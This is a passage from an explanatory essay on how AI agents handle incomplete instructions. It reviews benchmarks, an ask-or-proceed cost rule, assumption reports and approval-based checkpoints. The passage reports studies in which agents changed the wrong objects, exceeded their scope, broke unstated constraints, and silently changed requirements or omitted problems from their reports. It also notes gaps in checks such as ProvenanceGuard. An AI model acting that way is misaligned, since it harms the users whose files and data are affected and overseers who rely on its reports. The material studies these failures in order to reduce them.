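An agent that never notices the gap also proceeds in silence, and the user can't tell from the finished job whether it noticed.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

A question is worth asking when a wrong guess would, on average, cost more than the question. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

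p × L > c.

Suppose that, in the archiving example, the agent has a 20% chance of picking the wrong rule for selecting files, and that fixing the mistake would take 60 minutes. The expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, which justifies asking a question that takes the user two minutes. Suppose also that a wrong guess about compression is more likely, at 30%, but takes only one minute to fix. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes, so the agent should choose for itself.

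The rule can require a question even when the agent is fairly confident. If a mistake would waste 60 minutes and a question takes two, asking saves time on average once the chance of a mistake exceeds 2/60, or about 3%. An agent that is 95% sure has a 5% chance of being wrong, so it should still ask.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long tasks, lists three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it interrupts the user, delays the work until the answer comes, and erodes trust if the agent asks too much. The paper says an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but it leaves the combined calculation to future work. The delay can easily be the largest drawback. If the user has gone home, a two-minute question can hold up the archiving job until morning.

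An agent can make its questions less disruptive by asking early and grouping them. If a minute and a half of the two minutes goes on switching attention, a second question in the same message takes only another half minute. That is still too long to spend on settling compression, but it might be worthwhile for the 30-day holding folder.

The formula also works only if the answer leads the agent to the right choice. If the agent asks "How should I select the files?", a user who still hasn't thought of Riverside may well reply "by date". If the question has an even chance of leading to the right choice, its expected benefit falls from 12 minutes to 6. The agent would do better to ask whether Riverside's files should stay on the drive, since the project is still running.

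Stating an assumption can work almost as well as asking if the mistake is easy to undo. Suppose the agent archives the files and then reports what it did with Riverside. If the user reads the report straight away and can restore the files in ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, about the same as for asking, and the job doesn't have to wait. But stating the assumption helps little if the user reads it a month later or if nobody can undo the mistake. For example, if the agent has already sent a client's files to a cloud service that the contract forbids, it should have asked first.

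### Where the probability comes from

The rule's weak point is that it relies on the model's own estimate of p, the chance of a mistake. A language model that selects files by last-modified date because scripts usually do so may consider the choice safe for the same reason. If it puts p at 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes and it won't ask, even if the real chance is higher.

One way around this is to run the agent several times and compare the results. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already do, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran agents repeatedly on each new version. They call a gap *outcome-critical* if the agent fails every time, *divergent* if the results vary and some runs succeed, and *benign* if the agent reliably works out the missing information. If an agent selects files by date in one trial run and by folder name in the next,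 the user has evidence of a gap without relying on the agent's confidence.

But the runs can also all produce the same wrong answer. Pu and colleagues had to filter out cases in which removing a detail had created a different but workable task. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users when the ages are removed, and an agent may carry that out the same way every time. An agent that always selects by last-modified date would also produce consistent lists that don't suit the user.

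A designer can also write fixed rules into the harness, such as requiring the agent to ask before deleting any file opened in the past month. Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's estimate, so it protects Riverside's contract, which is read weekly, even if the model puts the chance that anyone needs it at zero. However, someone has to think of the rule beforehand.

Models sometimes recognise gaps that they fail to mention. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role different actresses have played in different films. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models did reasonably well on the ambiguous ones, often recognising 60–80% of them. When simply asked for an answer, the models nearly always gave one. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification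 most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models became even less likely to ask when they were also given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

The 60–80% figure makes the models look better at recognising ambiguity than they were. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have recognised all 575 ambiguous ones. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and recognised only 15–27%. The models are also old, and they were answering questions, which carries less risk than deleting files.

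Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages models from revealing doubts because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they did not test this explanation. Their results suggest that a harness could have the model list what an instruction leaves open before it starts work. Many of the listed gaps would be false alarms or trivial, and the ask-or-proceed rule could remove those.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

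An agent can't get far without a goal, but it may not notice that a constraint is missing. *AM-Bench* measures how much this matters, using seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. One version gave complete information. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here means the inputs, sources and practical details that the agent needs. The study ran every version three times with each of 20 pairs of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

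They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if it did both. All figures in the table are percentages. The repeated-success figures give the share of combinations of task, model and harness that succeeded in all three runs.

| Information | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Succeeded three times | Asked the user |
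|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 67.0 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

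Without a clear goal or context, agents usually stayed within the constraints but didn't finish. They used the most *tokens* (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when the context had gaps, about 67,000 more than the 107,000 they averaged with complete information. The researchers suggest that agents spent much of this effort finding and comparing possible sources.

With the constraints missing, agents completed the task as often as with complete information, but compliance fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. Every run that completed the task broke at least one of the original constraints. Repeating the job would not have revealed the problem, because the agent completed the task in all three runs in 67.0% of combinations, almost the same share as with complete information.

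The finished work may not reveal the problem either. In one task, the agent had to turn access logs into a report. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did this twelve times, under two harnesses, with either complete or ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in five runs the agent had opened material it was supposed to leave alone.

The 4.7% figure needs careful reading because the researchers scored agents against constraints that the instruction no longer contained. For example, the complete version of the meeting task forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that opening them exposes private data. The version without constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and even tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was following the instruction,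 but the researchers counted this as a violation.

The result therefore shows what can happen when a user relies on a constraint that appears in neither the instruction nor the tools. It does not show that agents disobey 95% of the time. A human assistant with the same instruction would probably have opened the packet too. The result also overstates the danger for users whose constraints are common sense, since a capable agent may know those from its training.

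The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, the agent is still forbidden to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present that material as part of the submission process, which gives the agent some reason to hesitate. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in 46.6% of runs and asked in only 5.8%.

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, presumably because they couldn't continue without an answer. They asked least often when constraints were missing, because they could still do the work. An agent that asks only when it is stuck will stay silent about Riverside, since it can delete Riverside's files without difficulty.

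Agents that leave a task unfinished don't always ask the user for help. In 112 runs with a missing goal, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness kept to the constraints but didn't finish the task. It asked the user for information in 55 of those runs. In the other 57, the user would have received neither a result nor a question.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete information. The success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The few agents that asked about constraints would often have benefited. The estimate probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and ignores any violation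 before the question.

### Wrong targets and exceeded scope

An agent may be unable to guess a constraint that nobody mentions, but it can notice some gaps in an instruction. If an engineer says "delete the old branch" and there are three old branches, the agent can see that it doesn't know which one to delete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to test how agents handle such instructions in operations work, which includes deploying software, managing servers and clearing out old data.

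The researchers built 69 tasks from documented incidents and known tool behaviour. They kept the environment and the correct action the same for each task and varied three things in the instruction: how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. This gave 32 versions of each task. Five combinations of model and harness carried them out, with nobody approving individual actions. The researchers compared the environment before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone further than the task required.

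Agents did one or both in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. The paper's headline figure of 55.8–67.8% is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. A user who wants to know what will happen after giving an instruction needs the lower figure, while the higher one is useful for deciding how far to trust an agent that has already acted.

How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within scope. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, the figure fell to 8.6%, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Vagueness about the action did less damage. Agents could often work out what to do if they knew which object the user meant.

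Pu and colleagues removed information from instructions and found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents than no mention of a file at all. The vague phrase often led agents to make a confident, wrong assumption, while a complete omission could alert them that something was missing. "Last year's project files" may be a phrase of this kind, because it sounds specific enough for an agent to start looking for the files straight away.

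An agent following the ask-or-proceed rule should act less and ask more when a mistake would cause more damage. Ji and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. The researchers' explanation is that a missing target suggests a question with a clear answer ("Which branch?"), while a warning about damage doesn't.

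In terms of the formula, these agents responded to some signs that p was high but hardly responded to L. This may be partly because the study had only two levels of possible damage and four levels of vagueness for the target. A small effect is still worrying when the higher damage level includes irreversible changes.

The type of task also affected how often agents exceeded their scope. They did so in 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks with a contained object, such as a branch or a build file. On tasks involving shared mechanisms, they did so in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure. The same difference could arise on the shared drive, where deleting one file affects only the people who use it, but shortening how long the drive keeps old versions affects everyone.

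These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in real companies. The tests used simplified systems, and Ji and colleagues accepted only one action as correct in each task. A real operator would also have more context and might have to approve the riskiest steps. The tested models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are no longer among the strongest. Still, given this pattern, users can take the easy precaution of naming the exact object whenever they know it.

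### Who asks, and how much the answers help

Whether an agent asks depends on both the model and the harness. In UnderSpecBench, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under one harness and 44.5% under another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, though they didn't test this separately.

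The harness made an even larger difference to one model in *AM-Bench*. Averaged over the six incomplete versions of the tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with the harness NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. Most of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, so other harnesses may differ much less. Still, you can't reliably predict how often an agent will ask from its model alone.

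Asking questions can recover much of the performance that agents lose when instructions are incomplete. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions and had a language model play the user. This simulated user had the original instruction but answered only questions about the missing information. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task at least once in three attempts when it had the original instructions. With two pieces of information missing, it did so on only 38.7% of tasks, compared with 80.6% when it also had the tool.

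With the tool, all five models gained 10.6–31.6 percentage points when one piece of information was missing and 27.4–41.9 when two were. None returned to its original level, even though the simulated user always had the answer. A real user might not, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few, so Pu and colleagues divide the gain in performance by the number of questions. This shows which agents make good use of a user's attention, but it treats every question as equally disruptive, even though a question at the start of the archiving job disturbs the user less than the same question at midnight.

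### Do stated assumptions help?

Stating an assumption avoids the wait for an answer, so agents that work for a long time before delivering anything have good reason to do it. Research agents, for example, search the web for many steps and then write a long report with references. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how three such agents handle incomplete questions, using a framework called UNDERSPEC-DR.

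Wen and colleagues studied what people omit from their questions by collecting those that three junior researchers had asked an agent over two weeks and then revised because the answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in questions from existing benchmarks, and scored the resulting reports against the original questions.

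Removing all three kinds of information lowered average scores by 25.8% to 64.8%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The references still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user could check every reference in one of these reports and find nothing wrong. One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

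The researchers sorted the agents' responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware was the most common response in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and type of gap, meaning the agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. In the other two, the agents most often stated an assumption. The agents asked in at most 18.1% of runs in any combination, and in many combinations they didn't ask at all.

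Reports with stated assumptions also lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed the gap, in three of the four types of incomplete question. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps and fill the mild ones correctly without noticing them. Reports with stated assumptions would then score worse because their questions were harder, so the result isn't clear evidence against stating assumptions.

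A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 questions have mild gaps, which each lower a report's score by 5 points, and another 100 have serious gaps, which each lower it by 30. An agent states an assumption for 20 of the mild gaps and 80 of the serious ones, and doing so has no effect on quality. The reports with stated assumptions lose an average of (20 × 5 + 80 × 30) / 100 = 25 points, while the others lose (80 × 5 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 10. Stating an assumption therefore wrongly appears to lower the score by 15 points.

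Stating an assumption could also do harm. When the researchers replaced the name of a particular fungus with "a fungus", one agent said it would interpret the question in terms of two related systems. It then spent part of its report on structures the user hadn't asked about, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent that covers several readings has less room for the right one. To separate the effect of stating assumptions from the effect of harder gaps, researchers could give agents the same questions and randomly choose which runs must state their assumptions.

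Even that experiment would not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption if it scored only the report. Stating an assumption helps because a user can correct it, and no user read these reports. A report that states in its first sentence that it covers lung bleeding may score no better for doing so, but the surgeon who asked the question can put it aside after reading that sentence.

Each model seems fairly consistent in how often it states its assumptions. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified their behaviour in 23 ways. One category is whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. Another is how the agent handles missing information.

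Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, though some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen and Google models often filled in missing details without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that silently assumes access to a car. A user who relies on public transport might book a place to stay before discovering that the plan depends on a car.

In another example, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use. A Claude model asks which device the child has, while a GPT model gives instructions for several devices without asking. Covering every case is a good alternative to asking when the agent is only writing advice, because the parent can skip the parts that don't apply. An agent that archives files can't do this, since it has to either remove Riverside's files or leave them.

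These habits were consistent across tasks. Song and colleagues profiled a model on half the tasks and compared the result with model profiles from the other half. The closest match was the same model about 90% of the time. Someone who has worked with an agent for a while can therefore have a reasonable idea of how it will handle gaps.

Asking the agent about its habits is less reliable. The models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched what they most often did in only about half the categories, and random answers would have matched in a third. This also matters for the ask-or-proceed rule, because a model that can't accurately describe whether it usually mentions its assumptions may not be a good judge of how risky they are.

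The habits can also be hard to change with an instruction. The researchers told two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way they used least. In the larger model, that behaviour rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of cases, and in the smaller one it stayed at 1.6%. More capable models might follow the instruction better, but a user shouldn't rely on adding "tell me what you assumed" to a request. They may do better with a model that already has the habit, or a harness that rejects any finished job without a list of assumptions.

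## Reporting what was filled in

A harness can reject any finished job that lacks a list of assumptions, but an agent could satisfy that rule by writing only "I assumed that the drive was working". To be useful, the rule must also define which assumptions belong on the list.

### Which choices to report

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives such a definition for programs written by language models. A choice counts as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

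1. The instruction doesn't state it.
2. The finished program behaves as if it held.
3. At least one other choice would also fit the instruction but make the program behave differently.

A difference on a single permitted input is enough for the third condition.

Wu's main example is an instruction to write a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, which proves that the user has logged in. A typical program of fewer than a dozen lines makes five assumptions:

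- It scrambles stored passwords with MD5, a weak method.
- Its tokens are plain identifiers that never expire.
- After three failed attempts it stops with a bare error.
- It keeps its sessions in memory, with no database.
- It searches its records one by one, without an index.

Keeping sessions in memory meets the third condition, because everyone has to log in again if the program restarts. Using MD5 makes stored passwords easier for a thief to recover, but the person logging in notices nothing, so "behaviour" has to include effects that ordinary users never see. The one-by-one search finds the same records as an index would, but more slowly, so it meets the condition only if speed counts as behaviour. Wu evidently counts it, since performance choices make up 22% of the assumptions in the study. That makes sense for delegated work too, because users often care how long a job takes.

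A system doesn't need to report the variable names it chose, because a program that calls its list of people "users" behaves exactly like one that calls it "accounts". It should report the name it gave the archive file, because colleagues may need that name to find their work.

The definition needs some changes for agents. Deleting files before or after checking the copy can leave the drive in the same final state, so the definition has to cover the actions as well as the result. A choice is *reportable* if the instruction doesn't state it, the agent acts on it, and another choice would have fitted the instruction but changed the actions, the outcome, the time or the cost. A program may receive any permitted input in future, whereas the archiving job runs once, on one drive. The agent therefore hardly needs to mention a choice that makes no difference on that drive.

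The first condition also excludes cases where the agent goes against the instruction. Song and colleagues studied tasks in which the user's requirements couldn't all be met. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, though some smaller versions didn't. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The user needs to know about these departures from the instruction at least as much as about filled gaps, so the report needs a separate list of them.

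### The assumption record

An *assumption record* is a structured report of one filled-in choice. It gives the choice, the alternatives, the reason, and what depends on it. Wu's version also has fields for the type of choice, how serious it is, and how confident the system is that it has identified the choice correctly. A record for the archiving agent's file-selection rule might look like this:

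| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Archive the files whose last-modified date falls in 2025 |
| Alternatives | Creation date; folder name; closed-project status |
| Reason | The instruction gives the year but not which date counts, and the drive stores a last-modified date for every file |
| What depends on it | The list L, the copy, and the deletion in step 6. Riverside's contract, last edited in November, will leave the drive. Its budget, which someone edits daily, will stay |

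The last row is the most useful to a user who has forgotten Riverside, because it lists a contract that the team would miss. To fill it in, the agent has to apply the rule to the actual drive and look for files that people still use. This takes more work than stating the rule, but here the agent only has to read some dates and an access log.

### Extracting records from finished work

AssumptionMiner produces its records in four steps:

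1. A language model writes the program.
2. A second request gives a model the instruction and the finished program. It asks for every decision that the instruction didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each.
3. In the same reply, the model puts these decisions into a fixed format.
4. An ordinary program takes keywords from each record, looks for them in the kinds of statement where such a choice usually appears, and marks the smallest matching piece of code.

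Asking for an alternative makes the model test each candidate against the third condition. In a preliminary trial on 30 tasks, this worked clearly better than asking for a list of assumptions. Asking the model which questions it would have put to the user before coding worked worst, because the model then listed questions about what might matter instead of the choices in the code.

The main study used 180 short programming tasks, with a reference list of 676 assumptions. The best combination of open models had a *precision* of 0.810, meaning that 81.0% of its records matched an entry on the list. Its *recall* was 0.823, meaning that it found 82.3% of the entries. The *F1 score* combines precision P and recall R:

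F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.810 × 0.823) / (0.810 + 0.823) = 0.816.

F1 is low if either number is low, so a system can't score well by listing everything or only the one choice it is sure about. By comparison, a program that only collected programmers' comments scored 0.225.

The 0.816 comes from a lenient test in which a record only had to be of the right type. If the reference entry was "returns an empty list when nothing matches", a record about a different error could count as a match. When the record also had to name the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. That is about 450 of the 676 assumptions, so a user who relied on these records would miss or misread about one in three. The 0.66 is approximate because a program judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and it agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

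GPT-4o wrote the reference list. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 entries for 30 of the tasks and rejected two. No one checked the entries for the other 150 tasks. The developers judged entries GPT-4o had proposed, so their review provides little evidence about assumptions it missed. The tasks were all in Python, with programs averaging 11 lines, and the models are no longer recent. Newer models may well do better, but longer programs are harder. Wu didn't test whether developers make better decisions with the records.

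Security had one of the lowest scores, about 0.5 even on the lenient test, though the study included only five security assumptions, so the figure means little by itself. The models sometimes missed choices that appear only as an omission, such as never saving a program's data. Similarly, if an agent never checks whether anyone is using a file, its log has no line about it. At other times the models invented precautions. For example, they recorded that tokens expire after an hour when the code contained no expiry.

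Wu considers a missing record worse than a false one, because a developer can quickly reject a false record. This is true if the false record sounds alarming, but a reassuring one gives the developer no reason to check it. A developer who wrongly believes that the tokens expire is worse off than one who has read nothing. The link to the code matters for reassuring records, because the developer can follow it and find that nothing there deals with expiry. But the links are often imprecise. On the assumptions that people had checked, AssumptionMiner's standard method marked roughly the right lines 57% of the time, and a version that used a language model did so 64% of the time.

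### Tracing an action back to the user's words

An agent that deletes files needs a check before it acts. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* describes one, called ProvenanceGuard. *Provenance* means where something came from, such as the sources behind a figure in a database. ProvenanceGuard looks for support for an action in the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the results of earlier actions.

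Checking what the agent filled in begins with its choice of tool. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, nothing supports using a tool that sends him money. The details, such as the amount, come next. An amount of $300 has no support in that request, but a rent payment of $1,700 can be traced to two months' rent at $850 a month. The text of an email doesn't need a source, because the agent is supposed to write it.

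Finally, a language model lists the actions that the request would support, without seeing which one the agent proposed. If it lists more than one, ProvenanceGuard stops the agent. For example, "handle it" could mean paying or declining a request for money.

In the archiving example, the year 2025 comes from "last year's" and today's date, and the deletion comes from "free space". Nothing in the instruction supports using the last-modified date over the creation date. Tracing each part of an action to its source separates what the user supplied from what the agent added.

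The last check is almost the same as Wu's third condition. Applied strictly, it would stop the archiving agent at every filled-in choice, including compression, and the user would soon turn it off. It works better as a way to find choices to report, while the ask-or-proceed rule decides which of them are worth asking about.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models. On 148 runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly because the request was incomplete, it missed an average of 2.1%. When the same models simply judged whether the action was what the user wanted, they missed 44.3%. On 62 faulty runs from a broader benchmark, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and simple judgement missed 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of 326 successful runs, compared with 31.2% for simple judgement. On 34 runs that people had marked as correct, it interrupted slightly more often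 than simple judgement (14.5% against 10.9%), but 34 runs are too few to show whether the difference is real.

ProvenanceGuard checks actions against the agent's own plan, so a misguided plan can make a misguided action look justified. It also saves time by skipping tools that only read information. But many of the constraints that agents broke in *AM-Bench* were bans on opening protected material, and a check that skips these tools would miss those violations.

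### Comparing the report with the log

Users have some reason not to rely on the agent's own account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the software practitioners surveyed expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. The survey did not measure how often agents make false claims.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what coding agents said with what they had changed on disk. Agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done, and most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. Agents more often stayed silent about a problem. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six tests, while Claude Code never did so. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six tests in Google's harness and in all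 six in another.

Six tests are too few to rank the products, but they show that an agent can avoid false claims and still leave out what the user most needs to know. The harness should therefore write part of the report from the log, including which files the agent deleted, where it sent data and which permissions it used. The agent can then add the alternatives and its reasons. If the log contains a deletion that no record covers, the harness can send the report back to the agent.

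### What to put first

Wu's programs contained an average of 3.8 assumptions in 10.7 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would contain about 355. It would probably need fewer records than that, because a long program repeats many of its choices and one record can cover all the repeats. But few users would read even 100 records carefully.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes how a long plan can hide a decision. In one example, a programmer asks for access rules for a website that manages conference papers. The plan includes a sentence about hiding reviewers' names from authors. The programmer accepts it without noticing that reviewers will still see the authors' names, or that there was a decision to make.

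Their tool, Aporia, instead asks yes-or-no questions before it writes any code, and it keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit. Early testers felt overwhelmed when it displayed too many questions, so it displays five at a time. Fourteen programmers each completed one task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, then described from memory what their programs did. With Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and its order, the researchers estimate that such mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia, though with so few people the true reduction could plausibly be from 45% to 92%. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload with Aporia.

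The study supports using short lists and early questions together, but it doesn't separate their effects. The programmers still failed to mention some of the rules in their code. They mentioned slightly more with Aporia, but the difference could have been due to chance.

With a short list, whoever picks the entries decides which choices the user can question. An agent that considers the last-modified date an obvious choice may leave it out, even though reporting it would have saved Riverside's contract. The user needs some control over the selection, or at least a fixed rule for it.

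The evidence suggests the following order. It is a proposal, not a tested design.

1. Choices that touch a constraint or a permission, including those that affect other people's files or send data outside the organisation.
2. Choices that nobody can undo.
3. Choices that probably differ from what the user wants.

Constraints come first because, as in *AM-Bench*, the finished work may not show that the agent broke one. Irreversible choices come next because a report about them is of little use once the agent has acted. The agent's estimate of what the user wants comes last because it is the least reliable. Ordinary code can often check whether a tool deletes something or whether a file lies outside the folder the user named, but only the model can estimate whether the user would have preferred another rule.

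For the archiving job, the rule for selecting files goes at the top of the list because it takes files away from colleagues who never agreed to it. The method of removing the originals is lower because a checked copy exists, but it would be second if the agent deleted them at once. The choice to store the files on the archive server is also low, though a choice to use cloud storage would be near the top. Compression appears only in the full list.

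This order can put a trivial matter above a serious one. Suppose an agent glances at a colleague's calendar and also translates a 300-page manual into Brazilian Portuguese for a customer in Lisbon. The calendar comes first, although the translation is a much bigger problem. Ranking everything by expected loss, p × L, would avoid this, but the model's own estimates could push Riverside to the bottom. A reasonable compromise is to rank by expected loss within each of the three groups and reserve a place near the top for the largest expected loss from any group. The report should also give the number of records left out and let the user open them.

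### Before, during or after the work

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically worked from start to finish and that users inspected only the result. Many users seem to want checkpoints along the way. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, cite a study with 48 participants in which 81% preferred them. In their own survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

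The part of the record that lists what depends on a choice also shows how long the report can wait. In the archiving example, the rule for selecting files determines the list in step 2, but the agent removes nothing from the drive until step 6. Once it has the list, the agent can send the record and start copying, which takes 50 to 100 minutes on the network described earlier. It has to pause only if the user hasn't replied by the time the copy is ready. Reporting the choice early therefore adds little or no delay, whereas if the user learns of it after step 6 and rejects it, somebody has to restore the files.

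Some choices arise only after the work has begun. If the archive server fills up halfway through and the agent turns to cloud storage, the user has to receive the record before the upload. *AM-Bench* likewise recommends that harnesses let agents ask about an unresolved requirement before taking any action that depends on it.

Shukla and colleagues' coding agent, Hedwig, sorts its actions into three levels of risk as it works. It carries out the safest actions without comment and lists them in a summary at the end of the session. It also carries out the middle level, but displays a line about each action for the developer to inspect later. It stops and asks before taking the riskiest actions. Hedwig adjusts the boundaries between levels based on the developer's earlier decisions, so it is less likely to ask about a file after five approvals for that file, and more likely to ask after three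 refusals.

In a small test, Hedwig handled 11 changes for a simulated cautious developer. It asked about all four that needed a question, and about two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, asked about only two of the four. For a simulated relaxed developer who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. A language model decided which questions were necessary, so the test shows how the two systems differ in caution but not whether real developers would be better off.

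Learning from approvals is also risky, because a developer who approves five changes in a hurry may train the agent to stop asking just before an important change. Hedwig partly guards against this by recording how carefully the developer reviews changes and by letting the developer set fixed limits that approvals don't loosen. The first two groups in the proposed order are good candidates for such limits.

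The final report should cover every reportable choice, including those, such as compression, that weren't worth an interruption. It also has to correct earlier records that are no longer true. For example, if a colleague's last-minute edit keeps Riverside's contract on the drive, a user who relied on a record from an earlier test run would look for the contract in the archive.

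## Explaining why a gap was filled one way and not another

In its assumption record, the archiving agent noted that the drive stores a last-modified date for every file. But the drive also stores creation dates, so this doesn't explain why the agent chose last-modified dates over creation dates. A user who has just found Riverside's contract missing will probably have another alternative in mind, and will ask why the agent selected files by last-modified date and not by whether their project was closed.

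### Purpose, preference and failure

A user who asks "why?" about a step may want to know any of these things:

- **What the step achieves.** The agent reads the dates in order to list the files from 2025.
- **Why the agent preferred it to an alternative.** Selecting by last-modified date frees more space than selecting closed projects.
- **Why an alternative fails.** The agent can't select closed projects if nobody keeps a register of them.

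The causal links in a finished plan show what each step achieves. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes how a program can follow these links from a step to the goal. In the archiving plan, the check in step 5 permits the deletion in step 6, and the deletion frees the space. But the links can't explain why the planner preferred this plan to the other 71, because it could justify their steps in the same way.

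Explaining a preference requires a record of the decision. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, suggest a format from engineering design that lists the question, the options, and the criteria for and against each option. In their example, a planner must pick which of six open problems to work on next. It always takes the first one on its list, so the only criterion is list position. That may be a disappointing reason, but Polyak and Tate insist that an explanation must reflect the mechanism the system actually uses. They note that planning researchers had paid less attention to decisions than to other kinds of rationale.

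### Planning again with the alternative

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. A *contrastive explanation* answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Researchers call the "that" the *foil*, and Sutton's questioner hadn't stated one.

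*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted the pattern "why A rather than B?". In the largest group, 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action rather than another in the same situation.

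The people in the study already understood the task well, which probably affected what they asked. Krarup and colleagues mention a project to automate drilling in which users first asked how the planner's model worked, then asked more about particular actions once they trusted it.

To answer a contrastive question, Krarup and colleagues turn the foil into a constraint and plan again. Let Π be the original planning problem and φ the constraint. They write the restricted problem as Π × φ, and any plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. Suppose that the archiving planner has a register of closed projects but selected by last-modified date. The method would then work like this:

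1. The user asks why it selected by last-modified date and not by closed-project status.
2. The system turns the question into φ: "the plan selects files by closed-project status".
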